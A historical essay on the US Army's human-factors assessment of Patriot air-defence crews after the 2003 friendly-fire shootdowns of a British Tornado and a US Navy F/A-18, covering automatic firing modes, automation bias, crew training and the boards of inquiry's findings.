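# The US Army's human-factors assessment of Patriot crews after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

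## How a Patriot battery engages a target and what its crew decides

Patriot is a truck-mounted system of radar, computers and missile launchers that the US Army first fielded in 1984 to shoot down aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Its computers do much of the work that soldiers did by hand on older air defence weapons. They find objects in the sky, work out what they are and whose they are, and rank them by the danger they pose. In one of its two operating modes, Patriot also fires at them unless someone stops it.

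During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The military calls the mistaken killing of one's own side or allies fratricide. The US Army and the British Ministry of Defence each held a formal investigation, called a board of inquiry. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the accidents. The study was led by John Hawley, a psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a personal history of the system, Hawley wrote that the Army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. How far he is right depends on what a crew sees at its consoles, what it may decide there and how many seconds it has.

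### The battery and its chain of command

A battery has one radar, a power plant, a group of radio masts, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the Engagement Control Station, from which the crew runs the radar and launchers. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual for Patriot battalions, describes the cabin as the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. The radar does not turn, so soldiers park it facing the most likely direction of attack, and it steers its beam electronically across that sector. Each launcher holds four PAC-2 missiles or sixteen of the newer PAC-3s, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter written when the PAC-3 was about to enter service. The PAC-2 explodes close to its target, whereas the PAC-3 has to hit it.

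Three soldiers work in the cabin. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, who is an enlisted soldier, operate the two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The Army assigns one console operator to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure that the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

A battalion commands up to six batteries. It has a similar cabin, the Information and Coordination Central, but no radar. A tactical director and an assistant work there and see the tracks from all the batteries. A track is the system's representation to the crew of an object the radar is following. When two batteries give the same object different identities, the tactical director decides which is right. The battalion can order a battery to engage or to cease fire, and it can change the firing rules in any battery's computer, but it cannot simply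 take over a battery. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), an Army-sponsored study of Patriot crews, describes the battalion's power to affect individual batteries remotely as limited.

Authority to fire comes from higher still, because Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told commanders to expect tight central control of their fire whenever friendly air forces held air superiority, to prevent fratricide. The Army also taught "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to prevent prohibited engagements, so an engagement goes ahead unless they stop it. Hawley explains that until the second shootdown of 2003, a battery could also fire in self-defence without waiting for permission.

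### From detection to a ranked list of targets

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual divides an engagement into nine stages. The manual predates the anti-missile upgrades, so it describes engagements against aircraft. In the first six stages, the tasks of the computer and the crew are the same in semi-automatic and automatic modes.

The radar searches its sector. Once it has a steady return from an object, the computer opens a track and reports it to the battalion. The crew normally leaves the search alone because any change can only reduce coverage, but an operator can drop a track or switch the radar off. The system also classifies the object by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar emissions). Determining whose object it is is a separate matter, which the Army calls identification.

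The computer keeps a running score to identify each track. Before the fight, soldiers enter blocks of airspace, such as a safe-passage corridor for returning aircraft or a zone that friendly aircraft must stay out of. A track gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to the corridor, and loses them for hostile signs, such as entering the prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer uses the total to classify the track as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Operators cannot change the point values, but they choose among three sets, for peacetime, increased alert and war. The battery's "identification friend or foe" equipment also sends a radio challenge to the aircraft. A valid encrypted reply, known as Mode 4, overrides the score and immediately makes the track a "true friend".

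Either operator can overrule the computer's identification with a switch. For example, if an aircraft the software has marked hostile or unknown gives a valid reply in an unencrypted mode, the tactical control officer may have to mark it as a friend by hand. The Army still preferred automatic identification because it believed this was quicker and more consistent and left the operators free to handle unusual cases. The identification setting is independent of the engagement mode, so a crew that authorises every shot itself may still be acting on an identity the computer supplied.

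Firing rules then limit which tracks the computer considers for automatic engagement. Under "weapons free", it considers hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" only hostile ones. It never considers tracks classified as friendly. "Weapons hold" rules out automatic fire, although the crew can still engage a hostile track by hand. The crew can set one rule for the whole sector and different ones for particular blocks of airspace, such as a zone where friendly aircraft refuel.

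For each remaining track, the computer works out whether it threatens a place on the battery's list of defended assets. The list includes the battery itself only if soldiers have added it. The computer then subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach the asset. If an aircraft is 90 seconds away and the interceptor needs 40, the crew has 50 seconds to launch. The computer uses these figures and the importance of each asset to build a queue of targets, which it checks every second and reorders when necessary. The assistant must press a switch again to see the new order, and a blinking track number means that the list on the screen is out of date.

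### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The modes differ in how the decision to fire is made. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. The queue is a recommendation, and the assistant fires by selecting a track and pressing the engage switch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it. The console shows the seconds remaining before each launch, and the crew mostly watches, though it can still order a shot by hand. The two people at the consoles follow their unit's standing procedures when choosing a mode.

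In the 1987 version of the system, a setting called operator override time fixed the minimum time a target had to stay in the queue before the computer could engage it automatically. The delay gave the crew a chance to question a doubtful track and object. Soldiers could set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and at zero the crew had no guaranteed time to object.

An operator can use that time to mark the track as a friend, put a hold on it, or order weapons hold for the whole sector. Commanders can also keep the launchers on standby. Hawley notes that the battery can then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returns a launcher to ready.

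Once an operator or the computer has started an engagement, the system carries out the remaining steps in either mode. The computer checks again for a hold or a changed identity, picks a launcher and sends one last friend-or-foe challenge. An encrypted friendly reply cancels the shot. If the challenge equipment is not working, the computer skips this check and continues. After launch, the radar guides the missile towards the target. Near the end of its flight, a PAC-2 sends what it detects to the computer in the cabin, which steers the missile to the intercept, whereas a PAC-3 finds the target with its own seeker.

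The crew can still abort a missile in flight, whichever mode it was launched in. In the 1987 equipment, one way was to switch off the radar, which destroyed every missile the battery had in the air. This also erased every track, a serious loss if real attackers were approaching. When a missile reaches the predicted intercept, the computer marks a probable kill. If no confirmation follows within a set time, the computer records a miss and evaluates the target for engagement again, so in automatic mode a second launch can follow.

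### Why ballistic missiles push crews towards automatic mode

A ballistic missile comes down so fast that a crew carrying out each step manually may fire too late. Hawley considers the engagement too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in it, and semi-automatic mode inadequate. In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, crews used Patriot against ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode and monitored it, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005). A hasty shot at a real ballistic missile also carries less risk than one at an aircraft, because the missile has nobody aboard.

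Aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles, so a crew that sees one at a distance usually has time to challenge it again or ask the battalion about it. Aircraft are also harder to tell apart, because friendly and hostile ones share the same crowded airspace. The computer may not have the information needed to identify them, such as that a flight is returning late or has a broken transponder. Even so, not everyone in the Army concluded that a person should authorise each shot at an aircraft. In 1987, when the U.S. Army was preparing Patriot to face large numbers of attacking aircraft, it named automatic as the preferred mode "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Ten years later, in its doctrine, the Army instructed batteries assigned purely to missile defence to engage aircraft only as higher authority directed.

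These instructions depend on the crew knowing whether a target is an aircraft or a missile. The battery uses the same radar and consoles for both, and the system's classification determines how the crew treats a track. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew works to the short timeline for missiles, and the rules for self-defence may also apply. Hawley and colleagues attributed the fratricides to tracks misclassified in this way.

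### The crew as supervisors

Psychologists use the term supervisory control when a computer runs a process and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. A Patriot crew in automatic mode does this by entering corridors and firing rules beforehand, monitoring the queue, and intervening when a track looks wrong. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic missile as "trading" control to the computer. The operator must then decide when to take control back.

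The operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the console, that might mean noticing a new track, realising that it is following the corridor for returning aircraft, and expecting it to descend towards an air base. Reading an out-of-date queue is an error at the first stage, perception. Drzymala and colleagues treat awareness of the system's own state as a separate problem, since a crew can monitor the airspace closely and still forget that its battery is in automatic mode.

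Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other information. If the display classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile, an operator with this bias approves the shot without looking at the track's speed and altitude or asking the battalion whether friendly aircraft are due.

Vigilance is sustained attention to a display on which little happens for long periods. A tactical control assistant may watch a nearly empty screen for most of a shift and then have seconds to recognise a false track, which is a track with no real object behind it or with an object of a different kind than reported. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this, and he ranks vigilance and situation awareness as the most troublesome demands that supervisory control places on a crew.

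## Doubts about automatic mode and the habits formed before the war, 1978 to 2003

Hawley recalled in 2017 that, decades earlier, he had asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the company had found the procedures for automatic mode, in which the computer engages targets on its own. The engineer, whom Hawley did not name, said that they came from Safeguard, a system meant for nuclear war and the first anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States put into service. The account rests on Hawley's memory, but it would explain why the automatic mode was a leap beyond Hawk, the older air defence missile Patriot was to work alongside, when the semi-automatic mode was only a small step.

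The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and gave it up as the superpowers limited missile defenses by treaty. Once a person authorized it to start, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that had to meet "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". Few friendly objects fly at that height, and in a nuclear attack a wasted interceptor matters far less than a warhead that gets through.

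Patriot works in the crowded air lower down, where the computer is much more likely to mistake what a track is or whose it is. Hawley calls its logic brittle there, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Suppose a damaged friendly jet with a dead transponder takes the shortest way home, through a prohibited zone. The computer's scoring rules count the route against it and make no allowance for battle damage. A controller who has heard the pilot's distress call would hold fire. The crew has to handle such cases, and can do so only with enough time and expertise.

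Hawley also criticizes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Crews could set firing rules in advance and object to a particular shot, but they had few ways to influence the computer's logic during an engagement. In his view, the Army adopted the mode without carefully examining how Patriot's operating environment differed from Safeguard's.

### The first studies and the first guidance

The Army worried about the risk to friendly aircraft before it fielded Patriot. The Army Research Institute, which studied how soldiers perform and learn, began research on Patriot's console operators in 1978. Hawley joined as a psychologist employed by a contractor. He had been an air defence officer in the early 1970s and knew the Hawk missile system and the still older Nike Hercules.

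Hawley, Howard and Martellaro (1982), in *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators*, reported the first year's results of one of these projects. They wanted to find out how the choice of operators, their training, the division of work between person and machine, and the doctrine for using Patriot affected the outcome of an air battle. They first needed a way to score operators, so they devised measures for the whole system, the mission and single console tasks, and programmed them into a Patriot simulator at Fort Bliss. They also worked out an index of difficulty to make the scores comparable, because an operator facing a mass raid will score worse than one facing a few aircraft. They then began to build a computer model of a console operator that could stand in for soldiers in later experiments.

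One study described what the Army expected of each operating mode, though it did not set out to test one against the other. In automatic mode, the computer would follow firing doctrine exactly and, in theory, choose its targets in the best possible way. Semi-automatic mode would probably perform worse, because people respond more slowly, make errors and can take in only so much information. The Army still chose semi-automatic mode, because it feared hitting friendly aircraft and because of a general distrust of automated systems. Patriot would operate in that mode "unless specific directives to the contrary are issued", and people would take part in every decision to launch.

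Hawley is therefore right that the fear of fratricide shaped the Army's first choice of mode. But his 2017 account is stronger than the one he and his co-authors wrote in 1982. He recalls that when Patriot entered service in January 1984, the guidance told units not to use automatic mode, whereas the 1982 rule made semi-automatic the default and allowed exceptions. The Army may have tightened the rule in between, or Hawley may remember it as stricter than it was. He also recalls that the early studies supported the case against using automatic mode on aircraft, because the logic was too brittle. In 1982, though, he and his co-authors attributed the Army's decision to distrust and accidental engagements, and they called the automatic mode "attractive".

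According to Hawley, one school of thought in the Army had wanted automatic as the preferred mode from the start. The Army kept the mode partly because Safeguard had made it available and partly because it might be useful in a Cold War battle. In 1982 NATO expected its forces to be outnumbered, often by five to one or more, and thought the imbalance in tactical aircraft was especially bad. A full Patriot battalion had 192 missiles ready to fire, and in a mass raid two people at a console might be the slowest part of the system.

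The U.S. Army's Patriot manual of February 1987 gave looser guidance, having operators choose between the two modes according to their unit's standing procedures. Hawley's history of the system does not mention this. He dates the Army's shift to automatic mode from the 1991 Gulf War, but a unit could adopt the mode four years earlier by writing it into its procedures. Patriot's targets at that time were aircraft, and Hawley thought automatic mode was least suitable against them.

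### What the Army took home from the 1991 war

In January and February 1991 Iraq fired Scuds, crude ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews engaged them in automatic mode. The Army had never before used Patriot against missiles in combat, and in Hawley's view "the genie was now out of the bottle". Automatic mode had been a contingency for a war in Europe, but soldiers had since used it under fire and come to believe in it.

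General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, predicted that historians of the Gulf War would single out Patriot as "the key", and he credited it with holding the coalition together. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the war, quotes him but adds that Patriot had weaknesses and almost missed the war. Sherman interviewed five senior technical managers for *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* and presented the rush to finish the PAC-2 version as a model of project management. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself", and that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unearned trust in automatic mode.

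The number of Scuds that Patriot stopped is disputed. Hawley doesn't judge the matter but refers readers to, among others, the physicist Theodore Postol, who told a congressional committee in 1992 that film of the engagements pointed to a high rate of misses. *Upgrades Give Antimissile System the Upper Hand*, published by the trade association AFCEA, credits Patriot with "partial success". If the critics were right, the Army had weak grounds for confidence in the system even against missiles. But a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown that automatic mode was safe for friendly aircraft. For that, the Army needed to know how often the computer mistook an aircraft for something else.

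Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of fratricide "close calls" in 1991, caused by classification and identification errors in automatic mode. No aircraft was lost, and he gives no number, specific dates or units. The reports are weak evidence of how often the system erred, but they suggest that some people in the Patriot community had heard of the problem twelve years before the fatal shootdowns of 2003.

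### The unpublished paper of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was back at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school, working on a project about automation in command and control. He read the existing psychological research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He recalls raising this several times with the people who developed the system and its training, and says he "got nowhere". To give these conversations a focus, he wrote a paper summarising the research and applying it to air defence. *The Human Side of Automation* was not published, but an Army investigator came across it after the shootdowns.

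Hawley says that paper was published as the Army Research Laboratory report of 2005, which has the same title. The 2005 text has no reference to an earlier draft, and it covers the 2003 war and much research from after 1992, so it is a poor guide to the exact words anyone could have read in 1992. The dates of the studies it cites are more helpful, because they show which warnings Hawley could already have given by then.

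Hawley and colleagues cited a 1982 book on vigilance for the finding that even motivated people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. They also cited a 1984 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, according to which operators displaced by automation are slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to act, and automation often increases the need for training. According to a 1983 review of automation on aircraft flight decks, this is partly because operators must master both manual and automatic operation, while the automatic mode deprives them of manual practice. A 1987 handbook warned against automating whatever can be automated and leaving people the rest. The remaining tasks may not add up to a job that anyone can understand, and then the operator cannot form a clear picture of what the machine is doing.

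The 2005 report bases its notion of automation bias on work published in 1996. Hawley could not have cited that work in 1992, although researchers had already warned by then that people skip checks when they believe a machine is infallible.

The remedies in the 2005 version are design advice, with no programme of experiments. It recommends that designers test an automated system with users early and make sure that the tasks left to people form a coherent job. The Army should expect a period of debugging in the field. Operators should be able to vary the degree of automation, and they should learn the manual work first so that they have a basis for judging the machine. Most of the sources for this advice, too, are old enough to have been cited in the original paper.

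### The research note of 1994

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) shows more directly what Hawley was arguing at the time. It describes work done for the Army Research Institute between October 1992 and September 1993. Some of its passages reappear almost word for word in the 2005 report, which supports his claim that the later text grew out of his work in these years.

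He warned that operators who only monitor lose situation awareness, so they are slow to detect an abnormal event and decide what to do about it. He also warned that their skills decay over time, until they may be unable to carry out the right steps quickly enough. Both problems go unnoticed in quiet periods and appear in critical ones, when the pace is high.

Hawley doubted that semi-automatic mode would solve the problem. It kept Patriot's operators involved by making them press keys and switches in response to the computer's decisions, work he thought the machine could do better. He compared it with the old practice of making inattentive operators write regular entries in a log, which people soon learned to do without thinking. Pressing "engage" whenever the computer recommended it could become just as mechanical, while decision makers were left with the impression that a person was in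 control. Positive control, he wrote, required "considerably more than perfunctory participation". The advice to stay out of automatic mode therefore has limits, since a crew that approves every recommendation in semi-automatic mode protects friendly aircraft little better than automatic mode does.

Hawley proposed flexible automation, in which operators choose how much of the work to hand to the computer and can change that choice during the battle. Patriot's computer already worked by rules, but programmers had fixed most of them in the software, where the crew could not see them. Hawley wanted the rules in a form that the crew could divide between itself and the computer. The level of automation could then be set anywhere between the two existing modes, and it could differ from track to track. For example, a crew might identify doubtful tracks almost entirely by hand and let the computer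 engage them once their identity was settled. Between air battles, planners would look for the kinds of target that the rules handled badly and write new rules for them.

He acknowledged there was no evidence that operators would choose sensible levels of automation, or that occasional manual work would keep their skills fresh. Other researchers had found that people easily forget which mode a flexible system is in. In a simulated air defence task, operators helped by an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) had more time for the most urgent tracks, but they handled less critical, though still important, tracks worse than operators without help.

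So he planned experiments using a simulator his team was building, which would run on an ordinary personal computer and let researchers change the displays, the rules and the division of labour. The future systems it would imitate had no trained crews, so the team planned to turn air defence into a simplified game that volunteers could learn in two or three days. Some of the research would examine how much manual work trainees should do before they supervise a machine, how they might become experts faster, and what practice would maintain their skills. Hawley cited the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who had suggested in the 1980s that automated plants were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation would not have.

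The team finished a first version in January 1993. The version meant to support the experiments was due in April 1994, but the contract ended for lack of funds and the experiments never took place. Hawley recalled in 2017 that the 1992 project ended late that year and that he moved on. His account either leaves out this later work or treats it as a separate project.

The response he described in 1994 was mostly indifference. He wrote that developers had generally failed to allow for how automation affects people. They still thought of operators as manual controllers with more complicated equipment, and the Army trained operators accordingly. He did not report that anyone had considered his argument and rejected it. Few people may have seen it. The 1992 paper was unpublished, and the institute sent the 1994 note only to the Defense Technical Information Center, an archive from which readers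 could order a copy.

The note was also a milder warning than the one Hawley remembers giving in conversation. It does not mention shooting down friendly aircraft or advise against using Patriot in automatic mode. He even raised the possibility that good computer aids would let less skilled people perform nearly as well as experts and so reduce training, provided that the harder decisions moved up to better-trained controllers at higher headquarters. An officer who read the note in 1994 would have learned that automation creates serious problems for operators and that these problems needed study, but not that the Army should change how it used Patriot before the next war.

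### "Trusting the system without question"

Meanwhile, the Patriot force's habits became more fixed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarizes the force's culture after 1991 in three precepts: react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Hawley put the precepts in quotation marks but gave no reference. He explained that several such phrases came from the boards of inquiry's classified reports, so outsiders cannot check who first used them or which units they described.

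Soldiers trusted Patriot not to confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. A series of the Army's own operational tests, in which soldiers try out a system under realistic conditions, had shown that it could make this mistake. The developers looked for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and better target recognition, but did not fully correct the fault in later software. The crews' training and written procedures did not cover it. Hawley is unsure whether anyone told the units about the fault, but writes that if someone did, it had little effect.

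Those responsible for the system assumed that operators would catch any mistake the computer made, but nobody tested this assumption. Crews could catch a mistake only if they suspected that the computer made them, and their training and procedures gave them little reason to suspect it.

Hawley does not date or count the tests, and his report does not include their results. His account of how the Army's specialists missed the problem is better supported, because it draws on a review of the files. The Army had set up a programme called MANPRINT in the mid-1980s to make sure that its equipment suited the soldiers who would use it. Some twenty years later, an officer who represented Patriot's users asked how the programme could have overlooked what the laboratory was now finding. Hawley and his colleagues read the available assessments and test reports back to the programme's start. They found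 much about controls, displays and symbols, and many questionnaires in which experienced users gave their opinions, but no discussion of whether the crew could still control the system effectively or was adequately trained to supervise it.

The assessors kept examining Patriot as a manually operated weapon even as its crew became supervisors. Test reports recorded some of the human errors that would matter in 2003, but the usual response was to call them isolated training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed. Hawley also found that the reports didn't mention well-known accidents with similar causes, such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 or the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988. He blamed his own profession, the contractor, and the Army's developers and testers. He had warned about these issues himself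 in the 1990s, which may have made him more alert to omissions, but others can verify them by checking the twenty years of reports.

In Hawley's account, the Army came to trust automation gradually rather than through a single decision. Each upgrade added some automation to meet a faster threat or a more crowded sky, and each changed the operator's job a little. Designers, trainers and commanders could see each one as a modest improvement, and nobody was responsible for assessing the upgrades' combined effect on the crew's job.

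### Who sat at the consoles

Crews need knowledge of their own to judge whether the computer is right. According to Hawley, the Army reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and the training that operators and crews received after 1991. He makes this claim in his 2017 recollections without giving figures or personnel records. In 2007 he had described putting inexperienced people in key positions as one of the air defence branch's "traditional" practices, which suggests that the custom predated the Gulf War. Both statements could be true if the Army had long staffed the consoles with inexperienced soldiers and relied on them even more after 1991. How much crew experience fell between 1991 and 2003 remains unknown.

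The positions concerned were the most important ones, at the consoles in the battery's Engagement Control Station and in the battalion's cabin. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that part of the cause was the Army's personnel system, which moved soldiers to new posts on an administrative timetable and seldom left operators in one job long enough to become good at it. He and his colleagues observed this first-hand only from 2004, when two wars were adding to the turnover. But they attributed a considerable part of the turnover to the system's ordinary working, and that part presumably existed before the invasion of Iraq too.

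Short stays at the console were especially harmful in a system like Patriot because the cases the computer handles badly are rare. To meet many of them, an operator needs a long time in the job or training that deliberately includes them, and rote drills did not. Bainbridge's point about borrowed skills probably applies here too. Patriot's first units could have drawn on soldiers who had learned to judge tracks for themselves on Hawk or Nike Hercules. By 2003 Patriot had been in service for nineteen years, and a young tactical control officer might never have worked on any other system.

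Trust in the machine also made this staffing look harmless. If the computer was always right, the Army lost little by having a beginner operate it, and the beginner had little reason to doubt it. Many people believed that more automation meant less need for human expertise. By 1992 Hawley had read research that contradicted this belief, but the training and assignments of the crews the Army sent to Iraq eleven years later still reflected it.

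## The shootdowns of 2003 and what the boards of inquiry said about the crews

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq. On both nights, the crews acted roughly as their training and the force's customs had prepared them to.

The British published a more useful account than the Americans did. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry's findings in six pages and covers the Patriot crew as well as the aircraft. Central Command, the American headquarters in charge of the war, issued only brief summaries. Outsiders know the Army board's classified report mainly through phrases that Hawley and his colleagues have repeated in print.

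### The Tornado

The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack. Its crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe challenge and got no answer. The track met all the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

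In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) quote an account that describes the person who made that decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant "fresh out of training". The British summary gives no ages or ranks and describes the crew as fully trained. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a lieutenant could meet the Army's standard with hardly any experience.

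*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to authorise the shot. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it is consistent with this account because it describes the crew launching the missile. If Scharre is right, keeping Patriot out of automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado, because the operator approved the launch without catching the computer's mistake.

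The crew made one check before firing, the friend-or-foe challenge. But the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. The British board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. An aircraft whose transponder has failed looks the same on the Patriot display as a missile without one.

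The crew had very little other information that might have led it to doubt the symbol. The British board says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning separately from its battalion, not in automatic mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had the proper voice and data links. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

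The battery's isolation may have deprived the crew of a second way to challenge the aircraft. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 as well as the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board suspected that poor links to the battalion had made them hard to get. It is uncertain how much the Mode 1 codes would have helped, because a power failure in the Tornado might have prevented it from replying in either mode.

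Knowledge of Iraq's weapons could also have made the crew doubt the classification. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew had likewise been trained to recognise threats in general, so they were poorly prepared to ask whether an Iraqi weapon would behave like the track on their screen.

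The Patriot crew could also have waited. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, and its flight path happened to match the system's threat criteria at that moment. The Ministry of Defence reports that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the crew did not have the aircraft's flight recorder data, and waiting would have risked the radar, and perhaps their own lives, if the system was right.

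The rules allowed a battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the computer had classified the Tornado as one. Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence, and the Army disciplined nobody. The British agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found them not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the system had misclassified it. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

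### False tracks and launchers on standby

The battalion involved in the second shootdown already knew that Patriot could display missiles that were not there. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) described what he and his crew saw while embedded with the battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers in its operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the symbols corresponded to no object. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false symbols before Kuwait.

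A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the invasion. According to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, the information did not reach Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have reduced the problem.

These soldiers did not trust the system blindly. They had watched it make mistakes, reported them to higher command and demanded an explanation from the manufacturer. But they had no reliable way to tell a false track from a real one. After a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier from that battery's cabin said he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

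After the Tornado was shot down, the first word to reach Echo Battery, which fired the missiles in the second shootdown, was that the dead aircrew were at fault. Press reports claimed that they had failed to turn on their transponder. The British board rejected the idea that the navigator had switched it off, but its findings came out more than a year after the Tornado was lost. The loss might have taught other crews that a battery could follow its rules and still kill friendly airmen, but a Patriot soldier who believed the early reports had less reason to change how he worked.

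The one change commanders made was to have batteries lower their launchers to standby. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The batteries stayed in automatic mode so that the computer could still engage a ballistic missile quickly once someone returned a launcher to ready.

The arrangement once again required a human decision before anything could fire, which was safer than relying on a crew to object in time. But the action that released the missiles was now a change in the launchers' status, which soldiers would normally think of as preparation. Anyone giving that order had to remember which mode the batteries were in.

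### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back towards the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F/A-18. Echo Battery was with American ground forces near Karbala, on the route to Baghdad, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks by missiles with chemical warheads.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. Together, the reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

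Riggs had left the battalion by then and relies on unnamed Army sources for that night, so this part of his account is weaker than the parts he witnessed. According to these sources, the symbol on the consoles looked highly credible and resembled none of the false tracks the soldiers had seen before. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The display also gave a launch point in Iraq and a point of impact at Echo Battery's own position.

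Agreement between batteries is weaker evidence if their radars share a fault, though a crew could reasonably take it for strong evidence. Hawley and Scharre attribute the track to electromagnetic interference, and Scharre adds that the way the units had arranged their radars may have been responsible. Hawley thinks there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker searched for the reported target and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time." Central Command held that the batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. The soldiers at the consoles could not have told these two errors apart, because both would have produced the same symbol on their screens.

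Seconds before the predicted impact, the battalion tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure. The computer had already classified a track as a valid target, and only the standby setting was preventing a launch. Once Echo Battery brought its launchers to ready, the system fired two missiles without any further order.

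The standby arrangement may even have encouraged the director to order the launchers readied too early. Launchers take time to ready, and a ballistic missile leaves very little, so an officer who wanted to keep the option of firing had good reason to start at once. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been a sensible precaution.

Press accounts differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post reported that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary, which says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and the missiles were then launched. That wording is closer to Hawley's version. The summary adds that someone violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gives no details.

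The crew could have pressed a tab on the console to see more information on the track, including its speed. A ballistic missile and a fighter fly at very different speeds, so this might have exposed the error if the track did come from White's aircraft. Riggs's sources say that the missiles launched before anyone could check. The display then showed the target as destroyed, and the soldiers celebrated. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

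About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery faced nearly the same choice minutes later. The second F/A-18 was still flying, and its symbol suddenly changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but its officers waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the front and had more time, but their decision still shows that a Patriot crew could question a missile symbol and use its own console to check it.

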